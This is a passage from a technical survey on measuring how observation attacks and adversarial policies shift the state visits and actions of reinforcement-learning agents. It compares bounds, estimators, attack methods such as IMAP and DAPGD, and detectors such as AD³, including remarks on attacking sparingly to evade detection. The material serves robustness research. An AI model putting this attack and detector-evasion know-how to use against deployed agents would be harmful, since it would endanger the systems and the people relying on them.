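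The sensor robot makes only one decision, so its visits are simply what happens at that step. MATCHED lowers the probability of each correct combination (going on a clear path and stopping at a blocked one) by 0.1 and raises the probability of each mistake by 0.1. The distance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2$$

The rewards range from −10 to +1, so the bound is $11 \times 0.2 = 2.2$, and the actual loss is 1.1. The table gives the same calculation for all four attacks. It also gives the distance between true states alone and the distance between the pairs of readings and actions that the robot could record.

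| Attack | Distance, true states | Distance, readings and actions | Distance, true states and actions | Bound on loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHED | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| SWAP | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 11 | 1.9 |
| ALWAYS-BLOCKED | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| REPAINT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the attacks changes the agent's path, so logging only the true states would show no shift. Applying the bound to the readings and actions would wrongly imply that MATCHED is harmless. The bound holds only for true states paired with the actions taken in them. In a game, if the victim's reward also depends on its opponent's action, each pair must include that action too.

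A small distance rules out a large loss of average reward, but the agent may lose nothing even when the distance is large, since an unfamiliar route can earn the same reward. The bound is also loose for SWAP, because it allows for the robot always driving into a blocked path, even though only one path in ten is blocked.

A researcher who can log true states and actions can usually log rewards too, and so compute the loss directly. The bound is more useful when the reward is unknown or disputed, because it holds for every reward function with the same range. It can't be improved without further information, because for any two visitation distributions, some reward function makes the loss equal the bound. That function gives the maximum reward wherever the attack makes visits rarer and the minimum everywhere else.

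### When only the last state changes

Suppose a game lasts 1,000 steps and the victim normally always wins. Under attack, the first 999 states are the same as usual, but the last one is a defeat. If each step has equal weight, the distance between the two visitation distributions is

$$\frac{1}{1000} = 0.001$$

and the win rate has gone from 100% to 0%. With discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$, the last step has a weight of only about four ten-millionths, so the distance is smaller still.

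This doesn't contradict the guarantee. If a win gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any reward, the average reward per step falls from 0.001 before the attack to 0 after it, which is the largest drop that a distance of 0.001 allows. Such a small distance can eliminate the whole reward because the agent receives it all in one step out of a thousand. To guarantee that the win rate in this game falls by no more than ten percentage points, the distance must be at most 0.0001.

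Averaging over time dilutes the measured distance. Comparing only the final states gives a distance of 1, and so does comparing whole trajectories, because every attacked trajectory ends in a state that no normal trajectory contains. But comparing final states works only if the researcher already knows which moment matters. The average over all steps would clearly show a robot that falls over halfway through a run and stays on the ground.

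### The largest ratio between visits

One alternative to an average is to look for the state-action pair whose visits increase by the largest factor:

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d'(s,a)}{d(s,a)}$$

Theorists call ratios of this kind *concentrability* or *mismatch* coefficients, depending on which distributions they compare. If $C = 5$, no set of pairs can become more than five times as common under attack. An agent that normally spends one step in a thousand in dangerous situations will spend at most five in a thousand there under attack. Similarly, if its predictions of future reward are off by 0.1 on average over its normal visits, they will be off by at most 0.5 on average over its visits under attack, provided that the error in each situation stays the same.

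The coefficient $C$ also limits the other distances. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of normal and attacked visits, total variation can't exceed $1 - 1/C$, and $D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ can't exceed $\ln C$. But $C$ can be large even when these distances are small. Suppose an attack changes only the final state of a 1,000-step game, raising the chance of defeat from 1% to 100%. Total variation is then about 0.001, but final states that are defeats become 100 times as common, so $C$ is at least 100.

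However, a harmless change can also produce a large ratio. If the agent enters a single harmless state that it never visited before, $C$ is infinite. It is infinite under MATCHED too, because the robot never went on a blocked path without an attack. Since the largest ratio often belongs to one of the rarest states, an estimate from samples can depend on whether that state occurred once, twice or never in the normal runs.

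*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) uses a mismatch coefficient for a different purpose, to prove that its method of training robust victims converges in a reasonable time. The coefficient is the largest ratio between how often the agent visits a state and how likely it is to start there, and the proof requires this ratio to be finite. A low value means that the agent often starts near the situations that matter, so it can explore them easily. The paper uses the most favourable of the opponent's equally good strategies, which makes the condition weaker than ordinary concentrability. According to the paper, the ordinary condition would require every state that an agent could ever visit to be a possible starting state.

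### Estimating the distance from samples

The discussion so far has assumed that the probabilities are known. For a robot with continuous joint angles, a researcher has two sets of logged states and has to estimate how much their distributions differ.

**Binned counts** are the simplest method. The researcher divides each number in the state into intervals, counts the visits to each resulting cell and applies the formula for total variation. This works for small board-like tasks. Chen (2024), in *The Effect of State-visitation Mismatch on Off-policy Performance in Behaviour-agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis, counted state-action pairs this way in Frozen Lake, a game on a small grid. (The thesis defines mismatch without the factor of one half.)

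The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. Hopper's state has 11 numbers, so dividing the range of each into ten intervals gives $10^{11}$ cells. With too few samples, the estimated distance is close to 1 whether or not anything has changed. For example, two clean samples of 1,000 states each, spread evenly over a million cells, share only about one cell on average. The estimated distance is then about 0.999, although the true distance is 0.

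**Nearest-neighbour estimates** don't need cells. If the $K$th nearest of $N$ sampled states lies at a distance $r$ from a state $s$, the density at $s$ is roughly

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{K}{N\, V_n\, r^n}$$

where $n$ is the dimension and $V_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In 11 dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes about 2,000 times as many samples. The power of $n$ also magnifies errors. For a humanoid robot whose state has 378 numbers, an error of 1% in $r$ changes the density by a factor of about 43. Real states are less demanding than these figures suggest if they lie near a surface of lower dimension, as the joint positions of a walking robot probably do, but the researcher then has to estimate that dimension.

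**A kernel discrepancy** compares average similarities. A kernel $k(x,y)$ is close to 1 for similar states and close to 0 for very different ones. With $X$ and $X'$ drawn from the normal visits and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the attacked ones, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

Kernel discrepancy estimates are averages, so their sampling error falls at the same rate in any dimension, but a given change becomes harder to distinguish from that error as the dimension grows. Suppose the numbers in a state are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and an attack moves one of them by one standard deviation. With a Gaussian kernel whose width is the square root of the dimension, the squared discrepancy is 0.18 when the state has one number and 0.001 when it has 378. A much narrower kernel would make every pair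 of states look equally dissimilar.

**The Wasserstein distance** between two samples is computed by pairing up their states, and in high dimensions even two clean samples have no close pairs. The error generally shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/n}$, so halving it in 11 dimensions again takes about 2,000 times as many samples. Another approach is to consider functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance, and search for the one whose average differs most between the two samples. Xu and colleagues point out that a neural network can represent only some of these functions, so searching with one does not give the true Wasserstein distance. The guarantee about reward also carries over only if the reward changes gradually with the state, and winning or losing usually depends on a sharp boundary.

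**A classifier** can learn to tell attacked state-action pairs from normal ones. If it sees equal numbers of both, the best possible output is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{d'(s,a)}{d'(s,a) + d(s,a)}$$

so $D/(1-D)$ is the ratio between the visits. An output of 0.8 means that the pair is four times as common under attack. The accuracy of the best classifier is $(1 + d_{TV})/2$, which is 60% for true states and actions under MATCHED. A real classifier usually falls short of the best one, so its accuracy on new data gives a cautious estimate of the distance. It can succeed in high dimensions if the change is easy to learn, for instance if one joint is always bent. But a simple classifier may miss a change in how two joints move together, and a complex one needs more data to avoid memorising the sample. Xu and colleagues find the same trade-off in their bounds: limiting the classifier reduces the sampling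 error, but a richer one is needed to ensure that similar visits mean similar returns.

**DICE (distribution correction estimation) estimators** can find the ratio without running the policy whose visits they estimate. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation learning, lists them and classifiers as the two main ways to match visits. The older approach multiplies the ratios of action probabilities along a whole trajectory, and the variance of this product can grow exponentially. If the data come from an agent that tosses a fair coin at each step, and the policy of interest uses a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, the product's variance after 1,000 steps is about 21,000.

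*DualDICE* (2019) avoids the product by searching for a function $\nu$ (unrelated to the attacker's $\nu$) that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[x(s,a)^2\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big], \qquad x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]$$

Here $D$ stands for the recorded data, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy of interest would take there. Averaged over that policy's visits, the terms of $x$ from successive steps cancel, and only the starting term $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)]$ remains. The second part of the formula is therefore the average of $x$ over visits nobody has observed. Minimising the whole expression separately for each pair then gives

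$$x(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

which is the ratio between the policy's visits and the recorded ones. Chen took the average of $-\log$ of this ratio over the recorded data to estimate the KL divergence between the two.

The derivation of *DualDICE* works only if $\gamma$ is below 1, while *GenDICE* (2020) also handles the undiscounted case. Because an observation attack leaves the dynamics unchanged, a researcher could in principle use such a method to predict from normal runs which true states the victim visits under attack. But these methods reweight recorded states, so they can't assign visits to states missing from the record, and an attack may succeed by taking the victim to those states. In high dimensions, the estimate also depends on how well a neural network can represent $\nu$.

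### An opponent that attacks only part of the time

Gleave and colleagues' adversary lay contorted on the ground, and a spectator could have recognised the attack from a single picture. Liu and colleagues asked whether an opponent could do similar harm while keeping the visited states closer to normal. In their model, the opponent follows its ordinary policy $\hat{\pi}$ most of the time, but the attacker takes control with probability $\epsilon$ at each step:

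$$\pi_{\text{opponent}}(a \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) + \epsilon\,\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s)$$

This could describe a hijacker who meets resistance, or an attacker who holds back to avoid notice. At $\epsilon = 1$ it becomes Gleave and colleagues' attack. Liu and colleagues prove two limits, for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\sum_s |d(s) - d'(s)| \le \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[G] - \mathbb{E}[G']\big| \le \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

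They conclude that an attacker needs a large enough $\epsilon$ to do significant damage, but warn that the bound on the return may be loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

At ordinary discount factors, neither limit excludes anything, even for a small $\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the first limit is 9.9, but the sum can never exceed 2. The second is 1,000, but the return can never exceed 100. For the limits to exclude anything, $\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.01 for the visits and 0.005 for the return. At the threshold for the return, the attacker acts only once in 200 steps.

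The limit on visits is so loose because half of it, 4.95, is the expected number of steps the attacker controls before the interaction ends. Adding up these steps counts the damage several times over, because the attacker can't move the whole distribution more than once. A tighter argument uses the probability that the attacker has acted at all before the end, which is

$$\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma+\gamma\epsilon} = 0.83$$

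The total variation distance between the distributions of visited states can't exceed this. Including the action at the current step raises the figure to 0.84, so the victim could lose at most 84 of a possible 100 in return, which would still be an almost complete defeat. At each step, however, the transition probabilities the victim faces differ from normal by a total variation distance of at most 0.05.

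Liu and colleagues tested the idea in RoboSumo, where multi-legged robots wrestle in a ring. They chose two attacks that won equally often, one with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and one with $\epsilon = 1$, and compared how each affected the values in the victim's observation that varied most. The attack with $\epsilon = 0.2$ shifted the distributions of these values much less. Two attacks can therefore win equally often while shifting these values by very different amounts. The researchers left out values that varied little, so they could have missed a change in one that is normally almost constant.

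They also measured the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances, in matches between robots shaped like spiders, ants and bugs. The constrained attacks, with $\epsilon$ at 0.3 and 0.7, again moved the observations less than the unconstrained one, and the same was true by KL divergence and Hellinger distance. But the constrained attacks were also weaker. In a separate table of results for victims without a defence, the attacker's score was 0.59 at $\epsilon = 0.3$, 0.78 at 0.7 and 0.90 at 1. The Wasserstein results therefore show a trade-off between harm and shift, and the evidence for equal harm with less shift comes from the comparison at matched win rates.

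### Using visits to search for attacks

An attacker can also use visitation distributions to find a victim's weaknesses. Most learned attacks explore by adding random noise to the attacker's actions, which may never lead to the situations the victim handles badly. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, added a bonus for reaching a wider range of states. Their method, IMAP, maximises

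$$J = J_{\text{attack}} + \tau J_{\text{bonus}}$$

where $J_{\text{attack}}$ rises as the victim does worse and $\tau$ sets the weight of the bonus. One of their bonuses, *state coverage*, is the entropy of the current visits, which is highest when the attack spreads them evenly over all states. Another bonus, *policy coverage*, uses the combined visits from all the attacker's earlier attempts, so it rewards reaching states that none of those attempts covered. Neither bonus compares the visits with the victim's normal ones, so a high value is not a shift score. A victim that wanders all over a maze as part of its job already has high state coverage.

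Zheng and colleagues estimated density as 1 divided by the distance to the $K$th nearest neighbour, without raising the distance to the power of the dimension. Omitting the power gives the wrong density but keeps the states in the same order, which is often sufficient for a bonus. They used this estimate on states with 11 to 378 dimensions in single-agent tasks, and 756 dimensions in games between two humanoids.

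In the single-agent tasks, the attacker altered the victim's observations within a size limit. The table shows the victims' average reward under a standard learned attack with no bonus and under IMAP with each of the two bonuses. The first four rows average over ordinary victims and victims trained to resist attacks. The last row averages over nine tasks in which the victim earns a reward only for reaching a goal.

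| Task | No attack | Attack, no bonus | State coverage | Policy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,346 | 1,306 | 1,345 | 1,149 |
| Walker | 4,224 | 2,850 | 2,853 | 2,513 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,513 | 2,462 | 2,433 | 2,427 |
| Ant | 5,058 | 1,544 | 1,672 | 1,520 |
| Nine goal tasks | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

State coverage made little difference in the first four tasks, where frequent rewards already guide the attacker. It helped somewhat more in the goal tasks, but not in all of them. In one where a humanoid has to stand up, the victim scored 0.99 both without an attack and under the state-coverage attack. The attack without a bonus lowered its score to 0.88 and the policy-coverage attack lowered it to 0.23, which suggests that seeking variety can help an attacker find a weakness but can also distract it from one.

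To limit the distraction, Zheng and colleagues reduced $\tau$ whenever the attacker's main objective got worse. With this correction and the policy-coverage bonus, the adversary in *You Shall Not Pass* learned to intercept the runner and won 83.9% of games, against 59.6% for Gleave and colleagues' method in the same tests. In *Kick and Defend* it won 57.0%, against 47.0%. Gleave and colleagues had reported a win rate of 86% in *You Shall Not Pass*, so some of the improvement may be due to a weak rerun of their method.

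In these games, the bonus can reward new states of the attacker's own body, new states of the victim's, or a mixture. When Zheng and colleagues set the weight on the victim's states to zero, the win rate in *You Shall Not Pass* fell back to about 60%. By their formula, the benefit came from driving the victim into new states, although they credit the term for the attacker's own states in their discussion.

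## How much the agent's choice of actions changes

An observation attack can lead the victim into new states only by changing its actions, so researchers can also measure the change in the actions themselves. Papers use "policy divergence" and similar phrases for three different quantities, which can give completely different results for the same attack.

### Three quantities with similar names

*Policy divergence* in the strict sense compares what the victim does on seeing the attacker's observation with what it would have done in the same state on seeing the truth. With total variation as the distance, its value in one state is

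$$\delta(s) = d_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))\big)$$

and a researcher can average it over the states the victim visits. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) builds attacks on a discrepancy of this kind, for an attacker who can query the victim's policy but can't compute its gradients.

To measure a change in *action frequencies*, the researcher counts how often the victim takes each action over whole runs and compares the totals with and without an attack, as Korkmaz did for Atari agents. The totals don't show in which states the victim took each action.

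The phrase can also mean the difference between two policies, such as a network before and after further training. A victim's network stays fixed during an attack, so this difference is zero. Theorems about two policies still apply to observation attacks on a victim without memory if $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$ is treated as the second policy.

For the sensor robot, SWAP changes the action on every path, so the average policy divergence is 1.0. ALWAYS-BLOCKED changes it on every clear path, which gives 0.9. MATCHED changes it on one clear path in nine and on every blocked path:

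$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.2$$

| Attack | Policy divergence | Change in action frequencies | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAP | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| ALWAYS-BLOCKED | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| MATCHED | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| REPAINT | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why a few changed actions can cost more than many

ALWAYS-BLOCKED changes four and a half times as many actions as MATCHED but costs the robot less. The *performance difference lemma* explains why. Let $V(s)$ be the return that the unattacked victim can expect from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then continues without an attack. The cost of the action is $V(s) - Q(s,a)$, which is negative if $a$ is better than what the victim usually does. The loss of expected return under attack is then

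$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \mathbb{E}[G'] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d'(s) \sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid \nu(s)) - \pi(a \mid s)\big]\,\big[V(s) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $d'(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the attacked victim spends in $s$. The loss is the change in actions, weighted by how much each action matters and by how often the attacked victim reaches that state.

To see why this holds, suppose the attacker interferes only with the first action. The victim loses the expected return that this action gives up. If the attacker interferes with the second action too, the victim also loses $\gamma$ times the expected return that the second action gives up, in whichever state the first one led to. Adding the later actions in the same way gives the whole sum. The teaching notes *Performance Difference Lemma* work through the algebra and cite *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*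 (Kakade and Langford, 2002).

The sensor robot has only one step, so the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ drops out. Stopping on a clear path costs 1, and going on a blocked path costs 10:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SWAP:} \quad & 0.9 \times 1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 \times 10 = 1.9 \\
\text{ALWAYS-BLOCKED:} \quad & 0.9 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.9 \\
\text{MATCHED:} \quad & 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 \times 10 = 1.1
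\end{aligned}$$

Half of the actions that MATCHED changes are the expensive kind, and ALWAYS-BLOCKED changes only cheap ones.

The attack at Xu and colleagues' junction is a more extreme case. It changes hardly any actions on average, but taking the bad road instead of the good one lowers the return by 198 points, so the loss reaches 9.9.

Policy divergence also depends on which states it is averaged over. Suppose a walking robot starts to lean once in 100 steps and normally corrects itself at the next step. An attacker leaves it alone until it leans and then reverses every correction. Averaged over the states of normal runs, the divergence is about 0.01. If the attacked robot spends half its time leaning, the average over the states it visits is 0.5. Another version of the lemma averages over the states of normal runs, but the lost reward for each action must then be calculated as if the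 attack continues afterward.

The table compares several measures with the three factors in the lemma.

| Measure | Change in action, state by state | Cost of the change | Visits under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy divergence, averaged over attacked runs | yes | no | yes |
| Policy divergence, averaged over normal runs | yes | no | no |
| Largest policy divergence in any state | one state only | no | no |
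| Action frequencies | totals only | no | no |
| Visits to true states | no | no | yes |
| Visits to pairs of true state and action | yes | no | yes |

None of these measures includes the expected return lost when the agent's actions change, and the likelihood of the observations includes none of the three factors. This loss is hard to estimate in practice because researchers usually estimate $V$ and $Q$ with networks trained on normal runs, and those estimates may be wrong in exactly the states that an attack brings about.

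An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the reward lost through a changed action can matter. They attacked simulated robots in two ways, with the same limit on how far each observation could be changed. Their maximal action difference attack searches for the observation that most increases the KL divergence between the victim's normal and attacked action distributions. Their "robust Sarsa" attack first learns $Q$ from the fixed victim's runs, then searches for the observation that leads to the action with the lowest $Q$. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes for ordinary victims.

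| Task | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in actions | Lowest estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

In Walker, the attack designed to change the actions most did no more harm than random noise, while the value-guided attack removed 80% of the reward. In Humanoid, the two attacks did almost equal harm. The comparison is valid only if the first attack found larger changes than the second, and it may not have, because such searches can get stuck. Even so, the Walker result would be hard to explain if the size of the change determined the damage.

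### When the attacker is another agent

Against an adversarial policy, the victim still sees the true state, so $\nu(s) = s$ and the policy divergence is zero by definition, however badly the victim plays. When Gleave and colleagues' runner fell over after seeing its opponent on the ground, it was acting exactly according to its policy for that observation.

A researcher can compare how often the victim takes each action when it plays the adversary and when it plays normal opponents. The comparison needs several normal opponents because a competent player also adapts to its opponent. For example, a goalkeeper should dive left more often against a kicker who strongly prefers the left corner.

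Another option builds on Gleave and colleagues' masking test, in which the victim sees a typical starting position in place of its opponent's actual position. At each step, a researcher could compute the distance between the victim's action distributions with and without the mask. This distance would measure how strongly the opponent's pose affects the victim's actions, but not whether the effect is harmful. In Go, a researcher could instead use a strong search program to estimate how much worse each of the victim's moves is than the best move in the same position.

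The lemma also has a version for this case. *Approximate Planning*, another set of teaching notes, lists a form that compares the same policy in two environments, and for a fixed victim the opponent is part of the environment. Let $P$ give the transitions with a normal opponent and $P'$ those with the adversary. If the victim's reward depends only on the state and its own action,

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \mathbb{E}[G'] = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} d'(s,a)\, \Big( \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P'}[V(s')] \Big)$$

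Here $V$ is the victim's expected return against the normal opponent. Each term measures how much worse the victim's next state is because the adversary acted instead of the normal opponent for that one step. The formula has no term for changes in the victim's actions, yet the loss can still be total.

### A guarantee from the largest change

Although a measure of action change omits the cost, it can still limit the loss if one assumes the worst about everything it omits. Zhang and colleagues prove such a bound for an attacker who must choose $\nu(s)$ from the permitted set $B(s)$. From any starting state, the loss of expected return is at most

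$$\alpha\, \max_{s}\, \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} d_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

where $\max |R|$ is the largest reward in absolute value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802. The return then always lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can cost more than 200. The bound is therefore empty once the policy divergence exceeds about 0.01 in a single state, even a state the victim never visits. If the policy is deterministic, one changed action anywhere makes the largest divergence 1, and the bound is empty for every discount factor.

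The constant is so large because some tasks really are that fragile. Imagine an agent on a cliff path that earns +1 for each safe step, and −1 for a fatal step and every step afterwards. Normally it never falls. An attack that gives it a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling at each step costs 0.1998 points of return. The bound gives 0.1980, slightly *less* than the true loss, because one term in the proof seems to lack a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Restoring it gives

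$$\alpha = \frac{2 \max |R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

or 20,000 in this case, and a bound of 0.2000. The correction makes little difference when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

A researcher who knows more about the task can get a tighter limit on the loss. If the $Q$-values of the best and worst actions differ by at most $C$ in every state, then by the lemma the loss is at most $C/(1-\gamma)$ times the average policy divergence over the attacked victim's states. For the sensor robot $C$ is 10, so the limit under MATCHED is $10 \times 0.2 = 2$, compared with an actual loss of 1.1.

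For deterministic policies, the most useful result is a proof that no action can change. Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents to keep their preferred action when each pixel changes by up to 1/255, then counted the frames in which they could prove that no such change would alter the action. In Pong and Freeway, they proved this for every frame in the test runs, so an attacker limited to these changes could not have lowered the score in those runs. In RoadRunner, they could prove it for only 47.5% of the actions, but the agent still scored about 44,700 under the strongest attack they tried, the same as without an attack. The attack may have left the other actions unchanged, or changed some of them without lowering the score.

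### Choosing a distance and a scale

KL divergence is a poor measure of change for deterministic or nearly deterministic policies. For the deterministic sensor robot, it is infinite under SWAP, ALWAYS-BLOCKED and MATCHED, so it can't rank them. If the robot instead follows its sensor 99% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, a reversed reading gives a KL divergence of 4.5 nats. At 99.99%, the KL divergence is 9.2 nats, although total variation rises only from 0.98 to 0.9998.

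A DQN agent estimates $Q$ for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, so it has no action probabilities. A softmax can convert the estimates into probabilities, but the result depends on the scale of the rewards. For example, estimates of 1.1 and 1.0 become probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, even though the agent still chooses the same action.

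Different actions can also be equally good. Atari Pong lets the agent move the paddle with or without pressing the fire button, which makes no difference during a rally. An attack that switched between the two on every frame would have a policy divergence of 1 without lowering the agent's score. Counting such pairs as one action solves the problem in Pong, but often the equivalence depends on the state. A robot can pass an obstacle in the middle of a corridor on either side, but it can only pass on the right if the obstacle is against the left wall.

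Continuous actions, such as steering angles, need a scale. If a deterministic policy steers at 0.1 radians instead of 0, the total variation distance is 1, and it would also be 1 for a change of a millionth of a radian. Zhang and colleagues call the distance "malformed" in this case and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each action before comparing. For actions a distance $d$ apart, total variation is then

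$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (Their published approximation is twice as large because it leaves out the factor of one half.) For a change of 0.1 radians, the result is 0.04 if $\sigma$ is 1, 0.38 if $\sigma$ is 0.1 and almost exactly 1 if $\sigma$ is 0.01. The researcher's choice of $\sigma$ can thus make the same turn of the wheel look negligible or total.

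*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) divides the change in action by the policy's spread if the policy is Gaussian. A deterministic policy has no spread, so the method uses the plain distance between the actions instead. This distance combines unlike quantities, such as steering and speed, so their units determine which one counts for more.

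### Attacks on the whole distribution of actions

Many attacks on agents with continuous actions aim at individual samples. In the usual adaptation of projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker draws one action at the true observation and one at the altered observation, then adjusts the altered one in small steps to increase the squared difference. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, argue that this is often ineffective because several actions can be nearly as good as each other, so the victim can avoid the damage by taking a neighbouring action. Their attack, DAPGD, uses the *Bhattacharyya distance* between the two whole distributions:

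$$D_B = -\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid \hat{s})}\; da$$

The divergence between the agent's action distributions at the true and perturbed observations is zero if the distributions are identical and infinite if they don't overlap. It is smallest at the true observation, so its gradient there is zero, and a gradient-based attack has to begin with a small random change to the observation.

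The experiments tested DAPGD on simulated cars in three tasks: reaching goals, driving in a circle and pressing buttons. The attacked agents were trained with TRPO for ten million steps, and the attacker could change each number in the observation by up to 0.1. The table shows average rewards over 1,000 episodes, using the better result from 50 and 100 steps of each attack.

| Task | No attack | PGD | TPGD | DAPGD |
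|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Button | 9.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

DAPGD reduced the reward by about twice as much as PGD in Goal, seven times as much in Circle and 1.7 times as much in Button. Its advantage over TPGD, the best of the seven rival attacks, was much smaller. Duan and colleagues report an average advantage of 18.67%, but it was 6.5% in Goal, 4.8% in Circle and 44.7% in Button. In Goal, the difference is smaller than the reported spread between experiments. TPGD comes from work on image classifiers, where it increases the KL divergence between the network's whole output distributions for the original and altered images. Most of the improvement over PGD therefore seems to come from comparing whole distributions, and little from the choice of distance measure.

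Duan and colleagues also found that the Bhattacharyya distance worked better than three alternatives, including KL divergence, in Button. But policies are commonly Gaussian with a spread that doesn't depend on the observation. For such policies, the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence, so an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient takes the same steps with either. Unless the spread varied with the observation, the advantage over KL divergence was probably due to chance.

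For victims retrained to resist PGD, they report an average advantage of 25.38% over the best rival attack. They measure the drop from the reward under a 50-step PGD attack rather than from the reward without an attack, so the figure overstates the advantage in total damage if PGD had already lowered the reward. None of the rival attacks is guided by estimated values. The experiment shows that an attack on the whole distribution beats one aimed at samples, which is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the largest change in actions can be nearly harmless.

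### When the true observation is missing

A deployed agent receives only the attacked observation, so its monitor can't compute the policy divergence directly. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) instead uses a network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions, then compares the victim's action distribution at the predicted frame with its distribution at the frame it received. A large difference signals an attack, and the victim can then act on the predicted frame. The method depends on the accuracy of the prediction, and even a perfect prediction would not detect Franzmeyer and colleagues' zero-divergence attack.

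*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) tested this defence on a DQN agent playing Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.01. The defended agent kept its perfect score of 21 against Huang and colleagues' method, which computes a new pattern for every input, but its average score was between −21 and 1 against four attacks that reuse one pattern. This may be because a constant pattern also appears in the earlier frames and so carries over into the prediction.

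Tekgul and Marchal's own detector, AD³, requires neither the true observation nor a prediction of it. It counts how often each action follows each other action, rather than how often each action occurs. The detector learns the normal probabilities from 12 episodes played by the agent in a safe environment, and its threshold is set using another 24 safe episodes. During detection, it updates the probabilities for the current episode at each step and computes the KL divergence between these and the learned ones. It ignores an opening period, 400 steps long in Pong, because the early estimates are unstable. It then raises an alarm if the divergence is far enough above the threshold within a window of 200 steps.

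Counting pairs reveals some attacks that plain totals miss, such as MATCHED applied afresh at each step when blockages last.

The tests covered three games, three kinds of agent and five attacks, with ten episodes for each combination. In Pong, the detector caught every attack and raised no false alarms. In Freeway, it was perfect in 12 of the 15 combinations and missed 20% to 50% of attacked episodes in the other three. It did worst in Breakout, where an attacked game can end after 112 steps. Against one attack on the DQN agent in that game, it missed four out of five attacks, and the same share of its alarms were false. Tekgul and Marchal chose the detector's settings separately for each game and agent by searching for the best score, so a defender who doesn't know the attacks in advance should expect worse results.

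In Freeway, the attacks that the detector missed changed few of the victim's actions, as few as 20% to 30% in some episodes. The victim's score stayed high in at least some of these cases, so those attacks did little harm. An attacker who knows about the detector could do more harm while still changing few actions. Tekgul and Marchal concede that attacking less often would help to avoid detection, but expect it to make the attack less effective. By the performance difference lemma, whether it does depends on which actions the attacker changes. MATCHED, for example, changes only a fifth of the sensor robot's actions, and the average return falls below zero.

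## The measures tested on the same trajectories

The results so far come from different agents, tasks and attacks, so they don't show which shift score works best. A fair comparison requires applying several scores to the same trajectories. Researchers usually do this by injecting a *fault*, such as sensor noise or a stuck engine, at a known step and checking whether each score rises.

### How to grade a shift score

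The usual grade is the *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a random score $A$ from after the fault is higher than a random clean score $C$, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(A > C) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(A = C)$$

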